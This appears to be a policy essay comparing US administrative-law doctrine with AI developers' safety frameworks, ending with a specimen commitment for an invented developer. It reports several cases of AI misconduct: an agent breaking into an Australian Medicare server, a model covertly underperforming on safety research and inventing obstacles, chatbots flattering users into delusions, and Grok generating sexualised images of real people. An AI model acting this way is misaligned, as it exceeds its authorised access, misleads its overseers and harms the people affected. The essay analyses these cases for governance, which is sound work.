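For forty years after *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), American courts accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable, which gave agencies an advantage that insurers lack. They could apply old statutes to new problems, but they could also relax old rules. In *Chevron* itself, the Supreme Court upheld the Reagan-era EPA's looser definition of a pollution source against a challenge from the NRDC, an environmental group.

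Two Supreme Court rulings have since reduced this freedom. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Clean Power Plan of 2015. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the EPA decided that this system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sunlight. The court had read "air pollutant" broadly enough to cover greenhouse gases in 2007, but in 2022 it rejected, six to three, a reading of "system" that covered the whole electricity grid. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

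In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), herring boat owners challenged a fisheries agency's rule that made them pay for government observers on board, although the statute didn't clearly say who should pay. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but need not accept it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and courts then check that the agency stays within that discretion.

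Supporters of these rulings argue that elected legislators should decide large questions. Agencies can also change how they read a statute after each election, which makes it hard for a company to plan a power station that will run for forty years. Critics argue that Congress rarely updates its statutes, and it last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, argued that Congress uses broad words because it knows it can't foresee every problem.

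Kagan's argument seems stronger when the harm is new. The major questions doctrine requires the clearest wording for the largest responses, but the legislators who wrote an old statute could not have written clearly about a problem they had never heard of. The doctrine therefore makes a general clause work more like a closed list when the stakes are highest. But a legislature that knows about the doctrine can prepare for it by stating that the agency may regulate harms nobody has yet identified, and how far it may go.

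The wording of an old law can cover new things if judges agree that it does. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits for making guns at home as "firearms" under a 1968 law. It noted that a beginner had assembled one such kit in 21 minutes. A few weeks earlier, in *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Court had ruled five to four that the EPA could not simply forbid a sewage plant from causing the sea to fall below water quality standards. Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA has to tell the plant what to do. The ruling is a serious setback for anyone hoping to use required outcomes in place of lists, at least in water permits.

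In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency doesn't authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

*Loper Bright* can also work against an agency that wants to regulate less. The EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as not covering greenhouse gases from cars, and the court hearing the challenge to that reading doesn't have to defer to the agency.

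### Letting citizens sue

Someone also has to bring a case before a court can adopt a broad reading. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has let almost anyone sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit, or the EPA if it fails to perform a mandatory duty. Suits against the EPA forced it to finish overdue reviews of air quality standards. Many later environmental laws allow similar citizen suits.

The person suing must normally give 60 days' notice, which gives the polluter time to comply or the government time to bring its own case. Penalties go to the Treasury, so nobody can sue just to collect them. The person suing must also have something at stake. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that people who had stopped using a river because they feared pollution could sue the company responsible, which had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times.

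Citizen suits work best for enforcing numerical limits and deadlines. They do much less about new harms, because a court can't order the EPA to perform a duty that depends on the agency's own judgment, and deciding that a new substance is dangerous usually requires that judgment. The suits can also be slow. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil over its complex in Baytown, Texas, in 2010, and in December 2024 a federal appeals court left a $14.25 million penalty in place.

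### Who interprets the laboratories' frameworks

AI developers mostly interpret their own frameworks. The table gives the wording that three of them use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" | The Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination" on whether the framework covers a model. It names nobody for other ambiguities. | Not stated |
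| Who approves | The chief executive and the officer "make the ultimate determination" | The chief executive or a delegate, "making all final decisions" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who amends | The board, "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust) | The same leadership, after the group's recommendation | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

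Anthropic's arrangement is the clearest, but the officer who interprets the policy also helps approve releases and propose amendments. The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The framework says the group can't "filibuster". A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities but doesn't publish the definitions, so outsiders can't tell whom to hold responsible.

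Developers have tended to interpret their commitments in ways that let them release their models. Gallagher describes two examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. xAI's framework barred any model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, reasoning that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google promised new evaluations for updates with "meaningful new capabilities", then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had done more.

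### "In conjunction with"

The best-documented dispute over a framework's wording concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model.

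The clause is in a table with separate columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are protections against the model acting against its developer's wishes. The risk column describes how a model that can get round OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The sentence in the table begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI argued that this phrase also limits the safeguards requirement, and that a model without long-range autonomy therefore doesn't need them.

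There is a reasonable case for this. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework staff are told to identify how a risk could arise and then choose safeguards for it. The only misalignment risk in that row requires long-range autonomy, so a model that can't act alone for long doesn't pose the risk the safeguard is meant to address.

The critics can point out that the condition doesn't appear in the column that contains the duty. The drafters included other conditions there, such as "for external deployment", so they could have added this one. An appendix to the framework is stronger evidence against OpenAI. It lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments a developer can use to show that its safeguards are good enough. That suggests that low autonomy is a way to satisfy the duty rather than a reason the duty never applies.

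The difference determines who has to prove what. The critics' reading required OpenAI to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading imposed no obligation until the model appeared to have it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the company had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in an outside laboratory's test of its ability to plan long attacks. OpenAI also conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on those risks. So OpenAI probably could not have met the duty if it applied.

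thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues that OpenAI broke its framework even on its own reading. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out, and thezvi thinks it should have treated autonomy in the same way. This would be consistent, although the framework sets no High level for autonomy and doesn't expressly require such caution.

A court applying *contra proferentem* would first ask whether ordinary interpretation settles the question. The critics seem to have the better reading, and if the court agreed, OpenAI would lose before the rule applied. If the court thought both readings reasonable, the rule would favour the one worse for the drafter, and OpenAI would still lose. It could win only by showing that its reading was clearly right. That would be difficult because its system card calls the wording "ambiguous", an admission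 that would nearly decide an insurance dispute.

A court enforcing California's SB 53 is less certain to apply the rule. A framework isn't a contract, and when a law that imposes penalties is unclear, courts often read it in favour of the person facing them. They usually do this because people deserve fair warning of what the law requires, but OpenAI wrote these words itself. A better objection is that strict reading may discourage developers from promising much. thezvi, who wants OpenAI held to its framework, concedes that SB 53 punishes the company for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

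The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its interpretation on the day it released the model, and the Midas Project pointed out that it could have clarified the text beforehand. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it doesn't seem to have published one. After the Hugging Face incident, the Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

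A drafter can avoid much of this by including a rule for doubtful cases. In a policy proposal, Anthropic asks Congress to require that any ambiguity about whether federal AI law displaces state law be "resolved in favor of preserving state authority". But under Anthropic's own policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer resolves ambiguity. Alder could promise that if a clause has two reasonable readings, the more protective one applies until the board changes the text.

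### What outsiders can enforce

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. Private citizens can't sue, so they can only complain if they think a developer has broken its promises. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating OpenAI, and no court appears to have ruled on the clause. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company that Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion, and thezvi wouldn't delay the release by even a day to avoid it.

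Developers can also choose which document the state enforces. In May, OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't repeat the disputed duty. The framework commits the company to safeguards "appropriate" to the model, a standard that would be much harder to enforce.

Anthropic separated its legal document from its voluntary policy before SB 53 took effect in January. It welcomed the law for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments. But its detailed commitments were in the voluntary policy, which California doesn't enforce, and Gallagher points out that the legal document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

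The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Besides demanding information, it can evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a risk, which gives outsiders a way to raise a harm that no developer has listed. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines, so a developer doesn't have the final say on what the law means.

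Anthropic's outside reviewers have no such powers, but they can publish their disagreement. Anthropic must commission a full review when a Risk Report covers a model that meets its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They get the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can say that Anthropic has misread a threshold, as METR came close to doing in August, but Anthropic can go ahead anyway.

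Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the 31st of that month. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the first auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

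Gallagher doubts that audits will help much while developers write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply, not the companies being audited. For the opposing view, Gallagher quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to set good technical standards. Even if Ball is right and developers write the standards, someone else could interpret them. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" would have found nothing wrong with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

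## A specimen commitment tested against harms of 2025 and 2026

Even a strict auditor can hold a developer only to the wording of its commitment. In 2025 and 2026, four kinds of harm appeared that fit this wording poorly.

### Four harms

Some people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day become dependent on it, or develop delusions that it encourages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many would have had the same problems without a chatbot.

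A year later, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds the claim that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children and keeps improving them. All the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, but the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's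 protections don't work as intended.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

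OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the stated aim was to make models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.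 The main problem was that Astra hid what it was doing.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January, xAI limited the feature on X to paying customers. Five days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

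### How the existing texts applied

The table applies five texts to these harms, using the version of each in force when the harm occurred. The chatbot harms have no single date, so the table uses the versions in force when the eight states sued. It applies each company's framework as if that company's own model had caused the harm. "Covered" means that the text clearly requires the developer to do something about the harm, and "arguably covered" means that a reasonable reader could decide either way.

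| Text | Dependence and delusions | Medicare portal | Astra's poorer work | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Outside. Category: persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". | Arguably covered. Hacking is a Tracked Category, but a test may not be a "deployment" (stage). | Arguably covered. "Undermining Safeguards" includes "deception". | Outside. Category: nothing similar on the list. |
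| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Outside. Severity: "existential threats" or similar. | Outside. Severity: "global catastrophe". | Arguably covered. "Sabotage", if it makes a "global catastrophe" much more likely. | Outside. Category: nothing similar on the list. |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Arguably covered. A model that changes "beliefs and behavior", but only under "misuse" (category). | Arguably covered. "Undermining human control", but only in "high-risk internal deployments" (stage). | Arguably covered. "Undermining human control". | Outside. Category: nothing similar on the list. |
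| SB 53's definition | Outside. Counting: "single incident". Also category. | Outside. Severity: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. | Outside. Severity: the same figures. | Outside. Category and counting. |
| EU code of practice | Arguably covered. "Public mental health" is an example, but the risk must be specific to advanced models (category). | Arguably covered. Signatories must always assess loss of control, but the risk must significantly affect the EU market. | Covered. Loss of control includes being unable to "reliably direct" a model. | Arguably covered. Non-consensual intimate images are an example, but older tools make them too (category). |

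Only one of the twenty results is a clear "covered". The EU code does best, mainly because of its long list of examples.

No company had listed a category for anything like the Grok images. Google DeepMind's manipulation level does describe a model that changes people's beliefs "over the course of interactions", which fits a user who slides into a delusion over several months. But the company files this level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, and there is no threat actor when a chatbot flatters a lonely user into believing that he has discovered a new physics.

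Astra's behaviour didn't clearly fit either of two OpenAI Research Categories, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards. Sandbagging concerns tests, but staff had noticed Astra's poor work in ordinary research. Undermining Safeguards means acting against safeguards "placed on" the model, and a research project isn't quite such a safeguard. If it does count, OpenAI may have to show that its safeguards hold up despite the behaviour, because Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The framework lists this only as a "potential response".

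The Medicare break-in falls outside the five texts mostly because it wasn't severe enough. All five deal with hacking or with models escaping human control, but reading program files on a statistics server is far less severe than a catastrophe. A high threshold makes sense when a company is deciding whether to halt a release, but less sense when it is deciding whether to tell the server's owner.

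There is also a gap in the stages of development covered, because the agent wasn't a product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to "significant agents deployed only internally", but it is unclear whether a test or training run counts as deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three weeks before the break-in, applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. Its definition of loss of control borrows SB 53's list of crimes. That list doesn't include breaking into a computer. It does include theft, but it is debatable whether copying a file counts as theft. In November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal use and external release, so its practice may now go beyond its framework.

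The limit to harm from a single incident matters most for the chatbots and the images. SB 53 has this limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of victims but doesn't require them to be hurt all at once. If even 1% of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis were gravely ill because of ChatGPT, they would number 5,600, but the framework would still leave them out because it has no category for their harm. Even if California deleted "single incident" from SB 53, the Act wouldn't cover the chatbots or the images, because they fit none of its pathways.

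### Narrow by choice

A company might reasonably want a text that deals only with catastrophes, because the committee that decides whether a model could help start a pandemic probably shouldn't spend its meetings on photographs of people in bikinis. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on its "most central measures" and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and to its research on social effects. Google DeepMind describes its framework as one part of a wider set of practices.

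Another policy did apply to most of the four harms. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would continue to study models' "relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. A year later, it updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and announced new protections for teenagers (OpenAI's *Safety*). xAI already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear, so xAI could dispute whether the ban covered them.

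These other policies are weaker commitments in that they mostly restrict what customers may do or describe how models should behave, and rarely require the company to stop anything or to act by a given date. OpenAI's incident plan, for example, has "a broad scope", and under it staff consider whether the law requires them to report an incident and whether other "external outreach is advisable". The public summary gives no deadline for that second decision. In the case of the Medicare break-in, 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Australia.

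General laws have filled part of the gap. The eight states didn't need to show that ChatGPT posed a catastrophic risk, because consumer protection law forbids misleading people about any product. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X under an online safety law. But investigations and lawsuits mostly come after people have been hurt, so a commitment that makes the company act earlier is still useful.

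### The specimen

The commitment below is an illustration written for an invented developer, Alder. To make the test fairer, its list names only dangers that AI developers had identified by early 2025. The word "psychiatric" in clause 2 reflects hindsight, since a drafter in 2024 might easily have written only "injuries".

> **Illustration: Alder's safety commitment**
>
> 1. **Named harms.** Alder will test whether each model helps with weapons or hacking, manipulates users, or acts without instructions. It will have safeguards against each of these harms before connecting the model to the internet, using it internally or releasing it.
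> 2. **Other harms.** Any other harm counts as named once Alder's models have probably contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (physical or psychiatric), or $1 billion in losses, across all incidents in one year. Alder then has 90 days to add safeguards.
> 3. **Search.** Every quarter, Alder will look for unnamed harms in complaints, outside research and its own test records, and publish its findings.
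> 4. **Interim limits.** If there is credible evidence that an unnamed harm has seriously affected 100 people, or that a model took significant action without instructions, Alder will tell those affected and restrict the activity responsible within 72 hours. The restriction may last up to 60 days.
> 5. **Reopening.** If a problem appears that the model's published risk assessment did not specifically describe, Alder will reassess the model and publish a decision within 60 days.
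> 6. **Review.** By 1 March each year, Alder will publish a decision to keep or change each clause. Until it does, it may not release new models.
> 7. **Interpretation.** An outside panel that Alder cannot dismiss will settle disputed wording within 14 days. Until then, the more protective reading applies.
> 8. **Narrowing.** Alder will give 90 days' public notice before narrowing this text. The old version will still apply to models already in training.

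Suppose Alder adopted this in January 2025 and its models then caused all four harms. The first five clauses would have applied as follows.

| Clause | Dependence and delusions | Medicare portal | Astra's poorer work | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named harms | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | No |
| 2. Other harms | Probably | No | No | Arguably |
| 3. Search | Yes | Yes, but late | Perhaps | Yes |
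| 4. Interim limits | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| 5. Reopening | If the assessment missed it | If the assessment missed it | If the assessment missed it | If the assessment missed it |

### Which harms count

Clause 1 is a closed list, like a named-peril insurance policy. It covers the Medicare break-in twice, as hacking and as uninstructed action. It applies as soon as a model can reach the internet, whether or not Alder calls that a deployment, so it also removes the gap of stage. OpenAI's agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so clause 1 would have barred Alder from running it with internet access.

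That limits safety testing. Developers test models with the safeguards off, and OpenAI's framework calls for a version that almost never refuses, so that staff can see what a determined criminal might get from the model. Alder could still run such tests offline, but it would learn less about how an agent behaves on real websites.

The clause fits the other harms less well. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user believes may not be manipulating anyone, though it would come closer to manipulation if, as the states claim, OpenAI used agreeableness to win trust. "Uninstructed action" is a better description of an agent that does too much than of one that does too little. Astra acted when it invented obstacles, but it is a stretch to call giving up early an action. Grok did what its users asked, and most of the people it hurt were not its users.

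Clause 2 is a catch-all, like the insurance that covered any notifiable disease. It uses SB 53's figures but adds up a whole year of incidents and doesn't require any particular pathway. These changes could bring the chatbot harms under the clause. If ChatGPT probably contributed to one in 10,000 of the 560,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania, and those cases were serious, they would count as 56 injuries, just over the threshold. However, someone would have to show that the chatbot probably contributed, and Alder could dispute that for as long as OpenAI can in court.

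The threshold would also cause false alarms. Fifty serious injuries a year is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, who will ask it about medicines, wild mushrooms and household wiring. Each of these could become a named harm that needs safeguards within 90 days. Alder could raise the threshold as its number of users grows, but then the most popular chatbot could hurt the most people before its developer had to act. Keeping the threshold at fifty and letting Alder address similar harms together, such as all bad medical advice, would probably be better.

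Neither the Medicare break-in nor Astra's poor research is known to have injured anyone, so clause 2 doesn't apply to them. The images may well have caused psychiatric injuries, but nobody has counted them. Alder could add "violations of people's rights" to the measures of severity, which would cover the images but also millions of ordinary complaints about copyright and privacy.

### Finding a harm and limiting it

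Clause 3 copies the EU code's duty to look for new risks. It could have helped with the images because there had been a warning in August 2025, when The Verge reported that xAI's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift for a reporter who hadn't asked for nudity. A search that autumn should have found the report, months before Grok began undressing people in images on X.

Outside research also gave some warning about Astra's behaviour. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described tests of whether models sabotage safety research when they work as assistants in an AI laboratory. Alder could have run similar tests on its own model, but it might not have learned much, because Astra can often detect when it is being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made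 its own tests much less useful.

Searching takes a lot of work when the evidence is in a company's own records. OpenAI had to go through billions of runs to find the Medicare break-in, and found it nearly eight weeks after it happened. Publishing the results also carries a legal risk. The states argue that the harms from ChatGPT were foreseeable, and a quarterly report listing delusions as a possible harm would help them prove it. Alder's lawyers would probably press for vague reports or shallow searches.

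Clause 4 is the most useful part of the specimen for three of the four harms. Like the EPA's orders for new chemicals under its reversed presumption, it lets some activity continue under limits while someone finds out more. In the Medicare case, it would have required Alder to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI did. It would not have helped anyone discover the break-in sooner. Given what happened to OpenAI's email, the clause should also require Alder to confirm that someone has received the message.

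Even 72 hours is a long time for the images. Grok made an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day during those eleven days, so a company that used the full three days could have produced another 800,000. A shorter deadline would be reasonable where staff can switch off one feature without affecting the rest of the product.

Emotional dependence is harder to limit because conversation itself causes it. Alder could shorten sessions, turn off the chatbot's memory of past chats or go back to a less flattering version. OpenAI did the last of these in April 2025, when it began withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model three days after releasing it. But a sudden change can distress the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

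The clause could do harm in Astra's case. The activity responsible was safety research, so the obvious restriction would be to take the model off safety research for 60 days. Alder would then do less safety research while the model continued to help make other models more capable. It would be better to keep the model on safety research and have people or other models check its work, but the word "restrict" doesn't clearly allow that.

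OpenAI has shown that interim limits can work inside a company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned.

Pausing something that customers pay for costs more. Suppose Alder pauses ten features a year for 60 days each, and each earns $3 million a month. Alder would lose $60 million. If nine of the ten pauses are responses to false alarms, the pauses are worthwhile only if the tenth prevents more than $60 million of harm. Delusions or mass-produced sexual images could easily do that much damage, but a company that bears little of it would count only its lost income.

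Clause 5 is a reopener like the one in Superfund settlements, and whether it applies depends on what Alder wrote beforehand. An assessment that mentioned hacking in general wouldn't specifically describe an agent that breaks into a government server while researching medical spending, so the Medicare case would probably reopen the assessment. The duty helps most with Astra, where nobody had to be hurt for it to apply. But no assessment describes every failure in detail, and engineers find odd behaviour every week, so Alder would need to limit the clause to problems that could change its conclusion on whether the model is safe to use.

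### Keeping the text in force

Clause 6 turns a scheduled review into a duty to decide, as a court did for American air quality standards. After the images in January 2026, Alder would have had until 1 March to say whether it was adding them to the list. Google DeepMind also reviews its framework at least once a year, but the framework doesn't stop it from releasing models if the review is late. Alder's default ban gives the people who want to sell the next model a reason to finish the review, but also a reason to accept a bad one, since a single sentence keeping every clause would lift the ban.

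Clause 7 borrows from *contra proferentem*, the rule that resolves ambiguous insurance wording against the insurer. It could decide the outcome for both the chatbots and Astra, because clause 1 covers them under only one of two plausible readings. Suitable panel members are beginning to emerge. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and on settling disputes (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Giving these assessors the final word on what a commitment means would be a much bigger step.

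Waiting for the panel could delay Alder's work by two weeks per dispute, or eight weeks in a year with four disputes. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident also lasted two weeks, and OpenAI wrote that the security work around it had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The rule also doesn't settle cases where neither reading is plainly the safer one, as with taking Astra off safety research.

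Clause 8 keeps existing models covered despite later exclusions, as an occurrence policy does for a customer. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. With 90 days' notice, the category would have stayed in force until mid-July. It still might not have covered the problem, because OpenAI had defined the category by how well a model could change people's minds, and this model mostly agreed with them. But outsiders would have had three months to ask what would replace the category, and a current example to cite.

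The notice period also delays good changes. If Alder found that clause 4 was keeping its best model off safety research, it would have to wait 90 days to fix the wording, unless the panel agreed that the fix didn't narrow anything. The faulty clause would still apply to models already in training for as long as Alder used them.
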